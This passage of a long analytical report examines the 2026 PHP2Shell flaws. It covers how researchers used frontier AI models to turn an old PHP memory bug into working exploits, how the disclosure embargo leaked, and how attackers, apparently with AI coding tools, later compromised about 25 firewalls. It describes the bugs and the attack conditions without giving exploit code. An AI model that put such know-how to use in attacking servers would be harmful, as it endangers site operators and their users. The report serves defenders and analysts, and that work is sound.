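But Taylor attributed the 15-minute figure to a member of PHP's core team, who predicted that exploits would start appearing that soon after the patch. PHP is free, so its maintainers, unlike vendors, have no obvious product to sell. Taylor's other explanations for the fear didn't involve money either. People already believed that PHP was insecure, they were nervous about AI, and the video demonstrating the exploit was memorably strange. Rumour also added to the fear, since early leaks gave the flaws a severity score of 10, according to Pearlman, when the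 real score was 9.2.

People were complaining about AI companies' warnings well before October. On 2 September Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, published a mock newsletter called *Welcome to FUD-tier AI!* (2026). The title is a pun on "frontier AI" and FUD (fear, uncertainty and doubt), an old term for selling things by scaring people. Martin made fun of a letter in which more than 100 companies, led by OpenAI, warned that time was running out for collective cyber defence. In the same week OpenAI had published another report on how its own AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

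The joke is a good one, and it's embarrassing for a company to warn about a danger that its own systems have just demonstrated. But the demonstration is also evidence that the danger exists. Martin was writing seven weeks before the PHP patch, so we can learn from his piece what he thought of the industry's habits, but nothing about that particular flaw.

The security podcast Risky Business, from the company that publishes Cimpanu's newsletter, called a late October episode "AI FUD intensifies". Around the same time, the newsletter ran a headline saying that another remote code execution flaw was "wrecking what's left of the internet" while everyone was looking at PHP. The headline is partly a joke, but together the titles suggest that someone could be tired of AI scare stories, still take the attacks seriously, and think people were worrying about the wrong flaw.

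Others have made the complaint about AI more generally. In The Batch's *Halloween 2026* (2026), the AI researcher Andrew Ng called fear-mongering an old tactic for getting publicity and influencing investors and politicians, though he agreed that AI creates real problems. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued in the New York Times in early December that AI companies profit from panics. Her example was a rumour that unreleased AI research had broken RSA, a common encryption method. Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI*, a newsletter post about her essay, that Anthropic's chief executive called for more regulation in the morning, the company's stock jumped, and the research paper that ended the rumour came out that evening.

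That sequence shows that a company can gain from a scare, but not that the company started one, and Parekh himself was inclined to disagree with Tufekci's view. Still, she describes a specific motive, which is that strict rules can favour the few companies large enough to afford to comply with them.

For PHP, though, motives are a poor guide to the facts. OpenAI gained both from the claim that the flaws were extremely serious and from the reassuring claim that AI had found them before attackers did. The calmer commentators have commercial interests too. Ng's newsletter advertises a conference for people who build AI products, and fear of AI is bad for that business. VulnCheck dismissed most public exploits as useless while announcing that it had developed a better technique. A commercial interest is a reason to check a claim, and outsiders could check the main claims here by running the exploits.

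### Whether the rest of the month was ordinary crime

Someone can accept that the PHP flaws were serious and still object to the idea of Black October as a whole. Criminals stole personal data, robbed cryptocurrency exchanges and tampered with software packages long before AI could help them, and governments were already using data-wiping malware. Two of the month's best-known incidents began before October. In November Britain's cyber agency judged that the AI-assisted attacks it was seeing were faster and cheaper but not novel.

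The people who expect a Hackening can reasonably answer that their forecast doesn't depend on the crimes being new. The Indian university case that Smith described was an ordinary theft of records, unusual only because the thief had so little skill. They expect a large increase in ordinary crime, committed by people who couldn't have managed it before. To refute that forecast, a sceptic has to show that the number of attacks and the skill of the attackers haven't changed much, not just that theft is an old crime.

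### A disagreement about timing

Taylor and Luitjes conceded more to the pessimists than their titles suggest. Taylor described AI as hanging over the internet like a huge weight that must eventually fall, but thought this didn't seem to be the day. Luitjes rejected the 15-minute deadline, but he called the flaw critical, wanted people to patch as soon as possible, and expected people and AI agents to find cleverer methods that need fewer attempts.

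The other side replies that exploitation won't stay difficult. Pearlman subtitled his article, published the day after the patch, "The end of 'too hard to exploit'". Like Mowshowitz, he thought AI had made bugs that had been dismissed dangerous. Calif's exploit supports this view, although skilled researchers built it. So does VulnCheck's technique, which gets past the memory protection that was defeating the public exploits. McIntyre said developing it was "far from trivial", which suggests that the barrier was real and that a good team could overcome it within days.

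Hutchins warned that attackers were already scanning the internet for vulnerable servers and probably had lists of targets ready for when a good exploit appeared. Andrew Obadiaru, the security chief at the firm Cobalt, thought defenders would have "days, not weeks" to catch up once a working technique reached the people who run botnets (networks of hijacked machines).

Taylor wrote ten hours after the flaws became public, and Luitjes and Greig wrote two days after the patch. By then the prediction of mass attacks within 15 minutes had proved wrong, but it was much too early to test a prediction about the following weeks, when attackers would have better exploits and many small sites would still be running the old version of PHP.

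## How AI helped find the PHP flaws and how the disclosure broke down

PHP's own developers, not AI, noticed the first signs of PHP2Shell in 2024. In August 2026, researchers using AI turned the suspicious bug into working attacks. If the models did most of that work, people with little expertise could probably exploit many other old bugs. But the danger is growing more slowly than the headlines suggested if the researchers did most of it.

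### What goes wrong inside PHP

Both flaws arise when PHP abandons a request partway through. Each request has a fixed memory limit, so that one badly written page can't use up all the server's memory. If a request exceeds its limit, PHP stops it with a fatal error and cleans up whatever it left behind.

CVE-2026-109618 is a mistake in how PHP handles running out of memory. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a request that reached its memory limit at the wrong moment could leave some internal data half built, which PHP would later treat as finished. Mistakes like this often just cause a crash, but an attacker who can influence the contents of the unfinished part may be able to make PHP overwrite its own memory, and use that to run commands.

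CVE-2026-109619 is a use-after-free, a bug in which a program uses memory it has already freed. A web server runs several "workers", processes that each handle one request after another. After a fatal error at the wrong point, a worker could keep a record of where the previous request had stored something, even though PHP had already freed that memory for other uses. The next visitor's request could then use whatever that memory held by then.

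PHP's security team scored both flaws at 9.2, but researchers demonstrated more with the out-of-memory flaw. They used it to take control of servers with default settings that run PHP inside the Apache web server, a setup called mod_php. The attack works there before any of the site's own code runs, so a login page offers no protection. On PHP-FPM, where PHP runs as a separate service, the attack had to go through the site's application. They confirmed that the use-after-free flaw could crash a worker, and one researcher used it to take over a real application running on mod_php. A site's exposure therefore depended on how PHP was installed, which many site owners wouldn't know.

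The journalist Brian Krebs reported in *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (2026) that the flaws affect every server running PHP 5.4, released in 2012, or later. Sites on PHP 8.5 need at least version 8.5.12 to have the fixes, while those on 8.4 need 8.4.27, those on 8.3 need 8.3.36 and those on 8.2 need 8.2.35. PHP 8.1 and earlier no longer get regular security updates, but the PHP team prepared minimal source-code fixes for 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026). Users of older versions could get a fix only if their Linux distribution or a long-term support provider offered one.

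### A known bug without a fix

PHP's memory limit had caused this kind of trouble before. In 2004 the researcher Stefan Esser discovered a way to attack servers through it, and he kept his exploit private because he thought the flaw was so serious. Two companies, Core and Immunity, later built exploits that they didn't publish either, according to *A Tale of Two PHP Remote Vulnerabilities* (2026), an illustrated account by the security firm Calif of its own work. The only exploits shared in chat rooms were fakes that attacked the computers of people who ran them. Esser now works with Calif, and his old discovery turned out to be useful.

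In 2020 someone reported to the PHP project that certain long variables could make PHP run out of memory and fail to delete its temporary files. The bug looked more like untidiness than a security problem, and little came of the report.

Calif and the Foundation give slightly different accounts of what happened next. Calif wrote that a 2024 audit by the security firm Quarkslab rediscovered the issue, and that it went unfixed because nobody had proved it exploitable. The Foundation says a PHP developer it was paying noticed the first signs while fixing something else that Quarkslab had reported. *Check Your PHP Version* (David, 2026), a security engineer's guide to the flaws, adds that the audit report didn't flag the bug. The Foundation was closer to events, so its version is probably right.

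They also differ on why the bug then went unfixed for two years. The PHP security team had a theory of how an attack might work but no actual route, and it put bugs with obvious consequences first. The team also drafted several fixes, but according to the Foundation, these would have broken existing programs, given attackers a new way to knock servers offline, or required changes to many add-ons that other people maintain. The team worked by consensus and feared releasing the wrong fix, so work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation called the delay "a structural failure".

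People had worried about this bug but couldn't agree on a remedy, so it doesn't quite fit Mowshowitz's picture of old bugs that people had dismissed and AI made significant. The working exploits of August 2026 gave the PHP team a reason to stop arguing and pick a fix. With a few more engineers or majority rule, PHP might have closed the hole in 2025 without an emergency. The team has since started moving to majority decisions.

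### Three reports in two weeks

Calif began its audit of PHP on 30 July 2026 under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI program. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) explains that the program gives open-source projects access to cybersecurity models that OpenAI otherwise restricts. Calif didn't expect to find anything critical, because it thought every AI lab had already gone over PHP thoroughly. The Foundation had arranged a scan with Anthropic's Claude Mythos earlier in the year.

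A few days later, after "asking the right questions related to Stefan's earlier findings", Calif had the out-of-memory flaw and a first exploit for it, against WordPress. Calif dates this to 1 August. Its researchers then looked for better variants and found two more, which gave them reliable exploits for both mod_php and PHP-FPM. On 11 August, Calif researcher Ryan A reported to PHP that an attacker could take over servers and that the root cause was the problem from 2024. OpenAI reported the same root cause that day.

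According to Wiz's timeline, which David quotes, Wiz separately discovered its first vulnerability on 19 August using its own Atlas system, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Within two days it had confirmed that it could take over sites running Drupal and WordPress without a password. It reported to PHP on 24 August. On 18 September, OpenAI sent in further ways to attack the same weakness.

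For at least two years, then, PHP's security team had looked at this problem without finding a route to an attack, and within two weeks in August three organisations reported one. Press accounts divided the credit in various ways:

- Sabin (2026), in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, wrote under a headline that credited an OpenAI model.
- Krazit credited Calif with the discovery, and had OpenAI and Wiz verifying it later.
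- EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted Research Identified One of Two Critical PHP Flaws* (2026) credited AI with only one of the flaws.
- The Hacker News named Wiz, Calif and OpenAI together.

The organisations' own posts settle most of this. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, published the day of the patch, says that Calif identified a critical flaw using GPT-5.6 Sol and that Wiz independently discovered and reported both flaws. This supports EconoTimes on Calif and means that Wiz did more than verify somebody else's work, though the post leaves out that Wiz also used AI. Calif had the first working attack, with a person at the keyboard, so the Axios headline gave the model too much credit. These stories hardly mention the PHP developer who spotted the problem in 2024.

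OpenAI's own contribution is harder to judge. The Foundation described OpenAI's report of 11 August as independent of Calif's. But Calif was working in OpenAI's program with OpenAI's model, and the two reports came on the same day, so OpenAI's report is weaker evidence that the flaw was easy to find than Wiz's discovery is. OpenAI also gave the maintainers tools for checking reports and exploits, and helped to coordinate protection before the disclosure.

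### What the models added

Wiz gave the most explicit account of AI's contribution. In a post that Krebs quoted, its researchers wrote that proving the flaws exploitable took a chain of steps "at the edge of what human researchers could practically achieve", and that frontier AI models had substantially lowered that barrier. Wiz sells security products and was describing its own achievement, so its account may be somewhat exaggerated. Still, the dates support it, because the bug was old and the theory of an attack was two years old, but the tools had changed by August.

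Calif's account suggests that pointing a capable model at the code wasn't enough, if other labs had already audited PHP with AI. The Mythos scan seems to be an example, because the Foundation would probably not have waited until 11 August to make the fix its top priority if the scan had produced a working attack. Calif added a person who remembered 2004 and knew that running out of memory was the place to look. Earlier in 2026, Calif had published research on PHP that looked for leftovers of other well-known kinds of bug and found nothing that worked by default. Its researchers were good and knew PHP well, but they missed this flaw until they asked a different question.

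A simpler explanation for the failed scans is that GPT-5.6 Sol was better at this work than whatever people had used before. *wp2shell* (2026), a security company's account of its own discovery, reports that in July a version called GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra took roughly ten hours and about $25 of computing to find a way to take over sites running WordPress. The flaw was the first of its kind in WordPress's core in almost a decade. WordPress is written in PHP, so people using the same model were already having success very close to where Calif looked next.

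These explanations fit together reasonably well, since an expert's hint narrows the search and a stronger model needs less of a hint. To test them separately, someone would have to give Calif's researchers the same number of weeks without the model, and give the model the same code without Calif's questions. Nobody seems to have run the first experiment, but something close to the second happened by accident in October.

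### One night and a basic prompt

Dan Lorenc's team at Chainguard found the same issue in one night, with only a Friday rumour and a basic prompt. If this account is accurate, it suggests that Calif's special knowledge was helpful but no longer necessary, and that many other people could have found the flaw too.

The result is less dramatic because Lorenc's team found the bug, which was always easier than exploiting it, and people had already come across it without AI in 2020 and 2024. Wiz had strong researchers and several models, and still needed two days to get from its discovery to a demonstrated takeover. Taylor's failure to find a working public exploit on the day of the patch also suggests that exploiting the bug was difficult.

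The other is the hint, because "something is coming in PHP" is valuable information even with no technical detail attached. To use made-up numbers, suppose a model picks out the right bug in one run out of 20. A team with no reason to suspect anything might try ten runs, which gives it a 40% chance of success, and then move on to other software. A team that knows there is a terrible bug in PHP will keep going, and after 60 runs its chance is about 95%. It is also much more likely to take the right answer seriously among many false alarms.

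That makes embargoes riskier. An embargo gives the maintainers more time, and does users little harm as long as nobody else finds the same flaw. If only five teams in the world could find a given flaw, and each had a 0.2% chance of doing so in any week, the chance that at least one would find it during a ten-week embargo would be about 10%. If AI raised the number of teams to 50 and each team's weekly chance to 2%, at least one would almost certainly find it before the embargo ended. If that team were criminal, it could exploit the flaw while users still didn't know they needed to defend themselves.

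PHP couldn't easily keep the embargo short, because both flaws sit in memory management and error handling, which nearly every request touches, and the fix ran to more than 10,000 lines. The maintainers were also busy with other reports. The Foundation counted 15 published vulnerabilities since 1 July, plus more than 100 reports that turned out to be invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. The duplicates are a small sign of the same problem, since they come from different people finding the same bug. AI helps the team check and group reports, but a person still makes every decision and works on every patch.

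### The disclosure, hour by hour

The plan was to release the fixes on 22 October, and according to the Foundation the secret held until 20 October. It then leaked out in stages. All times here are in UTC.

- At about 15:00 on 20 October, the two CVE numbers began circulating online, together with a wrong release time and a severity score of 10. PHP moved the release forward by a day.
- At 21:57 that evening, the security firm OffSeq recorded a request that looked like an attack on the out-of-memory flaw. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) is based on its honeypots, decoy servers that log whatever attackers send them.
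- At 03:02 on 21 October, Krebs reported, Cloudflare switched on firewall rules to block attacks on the sites it protects.
- At 13:40, PHP's security team released the fixed versions, 20 minutes ahead of the announced time. EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026) takes this time from a joint statement by the EU's cybersecurity agency.
- At 13:44, a notice went up on WordPress's news site, WordPress' *Critical PHP Security Release* (2026), urging site owners to update.

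The announcement of 20 October, which told everyone to be ready at 14:00 the next day, must have come after the leak, because until then the release date was the 22nd. The CVE numbers were already out and had given attackers a hint, so the announcement mainly helped the people who had to defend their sites. Announcing a serious flaw a day before the fix would have seemed reckless if the flaw had still been secret. The announcement also corrected the wrong release time.

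The CVE numbers contain no technical information, but a CVE number with "PHP" and "10" next to it is about as much as Lorenc's team had to go on. EconoTimes reported that proof-of-concept material, code meant to demonstrate a flaw, was also circulating. The Foundation's team hadn't found a working exploit in that material by the time the fixes came out.

The first leak came nearly 23 hours before the patch, so saying that the embargo broke more than six hours early is true but understates how early it broke. The six-hour figure probably better describes a later stage, when people who already had the fix were deciding whether to keep waiting. Lorenc decided not to wait and shipped fixed builds of PHP early.

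His reasoning is easy to follow, since withholding a fix doesn't protect anybody once attackers know about the flaw. But attackers can study a fixed build just as they can study a patch, so a company that ships early protects its own customers and may make things slightly worse for everybody still waiting. How much worse depends on what was already public, and quite a lot was public that morning. Even so, one early release makes the next more likely, because an embargo relies on every member believing that the others will keep to it.

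Moving the date forward also caused problems. Most operators install PHP from packages prepared for their system, not from source code. A volunteer, Ondřej Surý, was one of the people who had to get these packages ready on the new schedule. Krazit thought the process had been in some ways a model of how researchers and AI companies can work together, until it broke down "at the moment of truth". That seems about right, though the breakdown shortened the ten weeks by less than 1.5%. It mostly hurt operators outside the embargo, some of whom took their sites offline for the night.

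*AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes a five-stage plan that OpenAI had published by the day after the patch. Under the plan, a project's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first. That rule is sensible, but telling more hosts and firewall companies in advance, which protects more sites on the first day, still adds people who might accidentally reveal details.

The next serious PHP flaw, CVE-2026-115560, had no embargo. It could also let attackers run commands, and it became public on 23 October, two days after the PHP2Shell patch, with no fix available. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*, reported on 19 November that a fix was expected that day, and PHP's *News Archive* (2026) lists several security releases for that date. Users were therefore exposed for almost four weeks, compared with less than a day for PHP2Shell,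 so even a leaky embargo was evidently much better than none.

### Whether AI got there before the attackers

OpenAI's claim that frontier AI found the flaws before attackers did was prominent in the coverage. *PHP2Shell: AI found two critical flaws in 70% of websites* (Constantin, 2026), for example, includes it in its summary. The claim is compatible with Amazon's report that attackers were working on the flaws from 17 October, because Calif found its first exploit on 1 August, 77 days before the earliest activity that Amazon saw. OpenAI would be wrong only if attackers had discovered the flaws before August.

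That possibility is hard to rule out. To prove its claim, OpenAI would need to show that nobody used the flaws at any time since 2012. Researchers could search old server logs for suspicious requests, but many servers don't record the contents of what visitors send, and few keep logs for long. An intelligence agency with an exploit this good would use it sparingly. At least three private exploits existed for the 2004 flaw, and the public never saw any of them. OpenAI was right to qualify its claim with "to its knowledge". The claim is plausible and nobody has produced evidence against it, but such evidence would be hard to find.

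Amazon's sighting raises a different doubt, which is whether the attacks worked. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) uses "exploitation" in its headline but "initial attempts" in its summary. To show that attackers had a working zero-day on 17 October, Amazon would need evidence that a request ran commands on a server, not just that it resembled an attack. OffSeq was careful about this distinction with its own data, which can prove only attempts because its decoys record incoming requests but can't be taken over.

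It would also help to know who sent the requests. By mid-October many people knew about the flaws, and Wiz was working with PHP, Calif and OpenAI to measure the problem and check the patches. Firewall tests could produce traffic that looks hostile, and although Amazon can presumably recognise its own tests, it may not recognise everyone else's. However, Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*, reported that several security companies saw attempts before the patch, so Amazon wasn't alone in seeing early activity, although OffSeq's first sighting came more than three days after Amazon's.

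If the attackers were real, they may have learned of the flaws through rumour. The first attempts appeared on Saturday 17 October. If Lorenc's team heard the rumour on the Friday just before, word was spreading outside the core group just as the attempts began, and one night with a good model was enough to act on it. This is a guess from two dates, and theft or slow independent research would also fit them. If it is right, the embargo had started to fail three days before the CVE numbers leaked.

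The AI-assisted discovery gave defenders a head start, but if Amazon was right, the patch came four days too late. Calif's report reached PHP on 11 August, 67 days before Amazon's first sighting, and the patch took 71 days.

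## How much harm the PHP flaws did

Early coverage of PHP2Shell often confused the number of sites that ran PHP with the number that closed as a precaution and the number that attackers broke into. More than 20 million PHP installations may have had the flaws, and hundreds of websites went offline temporarily. The best-documented break-ins involved about 25 machines, which were firewalls, not websites.

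### What the 70% figure counts

Surveys of web technology visit a large number of sites and look for clues to the language behind each one, such as page addresses that end in ".php". They leave out sites that give no clue. If a survey visited 100 sites, recognised the language of 80 and found PHP on 56, it would report 70%, dividing 56 by 80 rather than 100. Surveys also count each site once, so an abandoned blog counts as much as a national tax portal.

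The flaws go back to PHP 5.4, so nearly every PHP site contained the faulty code. But Wiz's phrase "70 percent of the Internet affected", quoted by Alspach (2026) in *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation*, is too loose, because it ignores sites whose programming language is unknown and treats websites as the whole internet.

Counts of machines give a better idea of how large the target was. VirusTotal, a security service owned by Google, found more than five million internet addresses running PHP, according to Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* (2026). On 30 October, Arghire's *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* (2026) put the number of exposed, potentially affected instances at over 22.6 million. The two figures needn't conflict, because one address can serve many installations.

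A machine on such a list may still be quite safe, for several reasons:

- Its host may have protected it. WordPress.com, which hosts sites built with WordPress, told customers on the day of the patch that they didn't need to do anything, in Stewart (2026), *Your WordPress.com Site Is Protected Against PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities*. Those sites still run PHP.
- It may have the fix but report an old version number. Linux distributions often add a security fix to the version they already ship. A fully patched Ubuntu 24.04 server still gives its version as 8.3.6, as PixelsTech's *PHP2Shell: how to confirm your PHP server is actually patched* (2026) warns, which looks much older than the official fixed release, 8.3.36.
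- Attackers may have no way to reach it. The security practitioner Adrian Sanabria pointed out that PHP runs inside 12-year-old home routers, storage devices and office equipment. He rated these as low risk unless they are open to untrusted networks.

An owner can also wrongly believe that an update has fixed the site. If nobody restarts the web server afterward, its workers keep running the old code and the site stays vulnerable.

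### Sites that closed as a precaution

Governments closed some important services. Xinhua's *Critical PHP flaws prompt shutdowns of government websites across Europe* (2026) reported that Finland had suspended public online services and that Oxford City Council's website was down. The Dutch cybersecurity agency shut its site when people might well have wanted its advice. Washenko's *Government websites in the EU and Canada taken offline over PHP vulnerability* (2026) also reported shutdowns in Canada, and Information Age reported them in Australia.

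*Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* (Greig, 2026) gave a much higher total than the dozens Scribner counted. Operators were acting on a forecast of attacks. A researcher quoted in *Governments across Europe take sites offline over PHP security flaws* (Stanciuc, 2026) warned that "with AI, exploitation may happen instantly, on a large scale".

Most of the closures were probably short. PHP issued its public warning at about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, after the first leak, and the fixes were out by 14:00 the next day. A site that closed when the warning came out and updated as soon as the fixes were available would have been down for less than a day. The Internet Archive was back within 21 hours of announcing that it was offline. People could presumably still read 4chan, which had only stopped accepting posts. Sites on older versions of PHP may have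 needed longer.

These closures can't account for the billions of dollars a day in Mark's headline. If 500 sites closed, they would have had to lose an average of $2 million a day each to total even $1 billion, and many of them were forums, archives and council websites that sell little or nothing.

Emergency work probably cost more than lost business did. If a million organisations each spent three hours on it at $50 an hour, the total would be $150 million. These inputs are guesses, but each organisation would have had to spend 20 hours for the total to reach $1 billion, and most of the work happened once, not every day.

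### Attempts and break-ins

Security companies mostly measured probing, which means sending a server a request to see how it responds. A break-in requires the attacker's commands to run on a real victim's machine.

On the day of the patch, Dane Knecht, Cloudflare's technology chief, said the company was already seeing attacks emerge. Jake Knott, who heads threat intelligence at the security firm watchTowr, was seeing people try out tools they had built with AI. He said none had succeeded yet, but he didn't expect that to last long. Five days later, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that his answer was still a firm "No" on whether reliable, indiscriminate exploitation was happening.

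The published counts of attempts differ wildly:

- CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026), based on filters that its users run in front of their servers, gives 10,073 blocked attempts from 1,187 addresses between 21 and 25 October.
- The Delft Threat Intelligence Lab had recorded more than 50,000 requests from more than 600 addresses by the morning of 26 October, according to SC Media UK.
- GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) gives 209,276 attempts from 414 addresses between 21 and 28 October.

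GreyNoise recorded about 20 times as many attempts as CrowdSec, from roughly a third as many addresses. The gap probably reflects where each company puts its sensors and what it counts as an attempt more than how much danger ordinary sites were in. The same is probably true of the millions of attempts that other companies reported.

Known ways of exploiting the flaws take several requests to the same server, but half of the sources CrowdSec saw sent a single request in five days, and only 24 ever sent ten or more to the same sensor. On 22 October, 405 addresses arrived within five hours. Of these, 72% had recently attacked React2Shell, a 2025 flaw in other web software. CrowdSec concluded that this was one known fleet switching targets, and the fleet never came back.

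People who already knew how to run mass attacks seem to have tried PHP and given up. New addresses attacking PHP fell from 612 on the Thursday to about 130 a day over the weekend, whereas the number of addresses attacking React2Shell had grown 27-fold between its second day and its sixth. The operators of Mirai, a well-known botnet, also had no known success against PHP at first. Kovacs (2026), in *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge*, reported on 23 October that nobody had confirmed a successful compromise.

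The first proof that outsiders could make the attack work came from a decoy server set up by Adel Karimi, of the AI search company Perplexity. He recorded 35 requests that each gave the attacker a command shell. He had configured the server to make the attack easy, so his result shows that attackers had working code but not that the code would work on an ordinary site.

GreyNoise had recorded two successful attacks by the evening of 28 October, both from one address. A day later, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) gave GreyNoise's total as at least six. GreyNoise counts an attack as successful when commands run on one of its own vulnerable sensors, so all of these attacks hit decoys rather than real victims.

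CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, added both flaws to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 26 October. Federal agencies had until 29 October to install the patches. CISA named no victims, and a catalogue entry does not show how common the attacks are.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, wrote in an early report on 23 October that attackers had hit a European government agency through a vulnerable PHP application. Two days later it withdrew the statement because it couldn't confirm that the attackers had got in that way.

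Other alarming reports described preparation for attacks. The security firm CYFIRMA found a group linked to North Korea quietly scanning 216 servers, including some at banks, airports and government agencies. CYFIRMA had not confirmed any mass compromise by the group (Constantin, 2026, *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix*).

Some break-ins may have gone unnoticed. The security firm SentinelOne warned that an attacker could use the flaws to read passwords and access keys from a server's memory without running any commands, which is harder to detect. Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, told Information Age that confirmed compromises usually surface weeks or months later, after investigators have finished.

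### The firewalls that attackers took over

A firewall filters traffic at the edge of an organisation's network. Palo Alto Networks makes firewalls for large organisations, and its firewall software includes PHP. The company's advisory *Impact of Critical Vulnerabilities in PHP* (2026), published on the day of the PHP patch, listed every version of the firewall software as affected and gave no date for a fix.

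Until then, customers could protect themselves by letting only trusted internal addresses reach the firewall's management page. The company rated the urgency as moderate. Its severity score reflected the risk of an attack disabling a firewall, but not of one reading or changing the firewall's data.

Attackers did much worse than that within three days. On 25 October researchers at Dream came across files, including target lists and logs, from the apparently Chinese campaign that combined PHP2Shell with Fragnesia. According to Dream Research's *Chained PHP2Shell Exploit Roots 25 Servers* (2026), the attackers took over 25 servers in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea.

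The attackers found about 19,000 firewalls online and narrowed the list to 240 in their target countries that ran the software versions they wanted. They took over roughly one in ten of the 240, mostly on 23 and 24 October.

According to Greig, the attackers broke into 24 firewalls. On 22 of them, they only planted a web shell, a hidden page that would let them return. They concentrated on systems that appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government. One of its firewalls crashed and never came back online. The attackers obtained passwords, private keys and a plan of the network, and Dream thought they probably still had access.

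Dream relied mostly on the attackers' own records and did not name the maker of the firewalls. But Jones (2026), in *Palo Alto Networks firewalls compromised in chained attacks using PHP2Shell*, reported that Palo Alto Networks had confirmed such attacks on a small number of its customers' firewalls. The company also said that attackers were exploiting management pages open to the internet (The Hacker News, *Attackers Exploit PHP2Shell Flaws in Internet-Exposed Palo Alto Networks Management Interfaces*, 2026). The confirmation makes Dream's account credible, although the exact number still comes from Dream.

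The evidence of AI's role in the campaign is weaker. Dream found the coding tool Claude Code installed on the attackers' systems, along with an AI hacking platform set up to use two Chinese models. It had no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit, but inferred AI assistance from the style of about 40 scripts. Dream also dated the campaign's first preparations to 8 October, nearly two weeks before the patch. The attackers may have known of the flaws by then, or they may have been setting up machines for another purpose.

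The damage was greater than a comparison of 25 with 22.6 million suggests. Breaking into a small website usually exposes that site and its database, but a firewall sits in front of everything an organisation runs. In at least one case, the attackers went on from the firewall to the directory that lists the organisation's users and controls their access.

### Patching, old versions and later flaws

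PHP was built into Palo Alto Networks' firewalls, so customers couldn't install PHP's update themselves and had to wait for the company. Its fix for Fragnesia took even longer. Arghire (2026) reported the Fragnesia fix on 25 November, a month after the attacks, in *Palo Alto Networks Patches Fragnesia Flaw Used to Root Firewalls*.

It is hard to say how fast people patched ordinary servers. The great majority of internet-facing PHP services were running affected versions the day after the patch, and 22.6 million instances were still potentially affected eight days later. These figures are compatible with big hosts patching quickly and nearly everybody else patching slowly, but they come from different counts, so they can't be used to calculate a patching rate.

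The *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* from Censys, a company that scans the internet, uses a better method. It records when a service that previously reported an affected version first reports a fixed one. Even this method will miss many repairs, because a server like the patched Ubuntu machine reports the same version number after the repair.

Any such count will also level off well above zero, because the PHP project has no regular release for version 8.1 or older. Arghire reported the day after the patch that many servers run outdated versions. The project has source-code fixes for some of these versions, but they help only where somebody builds and installs them.

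O'Reilly said many organisations can't move to a current version of PHP because their programs depend on the old one in too many ways, and he expected these servers to be targets for a long time. The firewalls in Dream's report also ran old versions, PHP 8.0 and 7.4. John Gallagher of the security company Viakoo advised replacing devices that their makers no longer support and taking them off the network.

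The next PHP flaw, CVE-2026-115560, caused much less trouble than the four-week wait for a fix would suggest. Attackers can exploit it only if an application changes a particular session setting while running and has upload progress tracking turned on. Elizabeth Barron, the PHP Foundation's executive director, said the foundation doesn't expect anyone to use that setup in practice.

On 23 November, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) described a flaw that could again let attackers run commands by interrupting PHP at the wrong moment. The October patch apparently didn't stop every attack of this kind. Operators could protect themselves by switching off upload tracking, which some had already done because of PHP2Shell. Saving the fix for a routine release was therefore probably reasonable, especially as another emergency would have taken attention that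 operators still needed for the first two flaws.

### Why so few sites fell

By late November the known toll had barely risen. Arghire's report of 25 November still put the toll of the firewall campaign at 25 servers. That number could easily grow, given O'Reilly's warning about late discoveries, but a wave of defaced, encrypted or wiped websites would have been hard to miss.

Whittaker was right that mass hacking did not happen, but quick patching can't have been the main reason. Nine days after the patch, millions of servers still appeared to be running affected versions, and Arghire reported that attackers hadn't compromised a single WordPress site. Firewall rules and early fixes at the big hosts must have helped. But it is easier to explain why the fleet tried PHP for five hours and left if the flaws were hard to exploit, as Taylor and Luitjes had argued. Mowshowitz's comparison with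 Y2K fits less well, because it implies that unpatched servers should have been in serious trouble.

That difficulty may not last. The security firm Trail of Bits has an unreleased exploit that its chief executive calls "production-grade". He said it works against standard setups with several workers and normal memory limits. Sanabria thought somebody else would eventually match it.

The firewall attacks support a narrower version of what Mowshowitz and Krugman feared. A capable group adapted a newly public flaw to chosen targets where defenders had no fix to install, and broke in within about three days of the patch. The alarm wasn't exaggerated for the owners of those firewalls. Their best available protection was to take the management page off the internet.

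## Whether AI was behind the month's other software flaws and compromises

Foster thought that almost any item on his October list would have been the worst security incident of an average month in the past 25 years. The people who made PHP2Shell exploitable described how they used AI. For the rest of the month's flaws and compromises, the evidence is much thinner. Nine of the most serious cases sort by cause like this:

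- No case has a documented AI discovery behind it.
- Two came from old negligence that somebody finally noticed. Both happened at companies that issue TLS certificates, eMudhra and GoDaddy.
- Three were deliberate: the hijacking of three countries' internet domains, the poisoned LiteLLM package and a compromised extension for Claude Code.
- Four remain unknown. They are a flaw in Google's Brotli compression library, one in server firmware, one in Linux's networking code, and a batch of Linux flaws that somebody posted in public too early.

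"Unknown" means that it isn't established who found the flaw or whether AI helped. AI could have found any of those four, and some people suspect that it also helped to expose eMudhra's mistake. So AI may have found anywhere from none to five of the nine.

### A private key of 4

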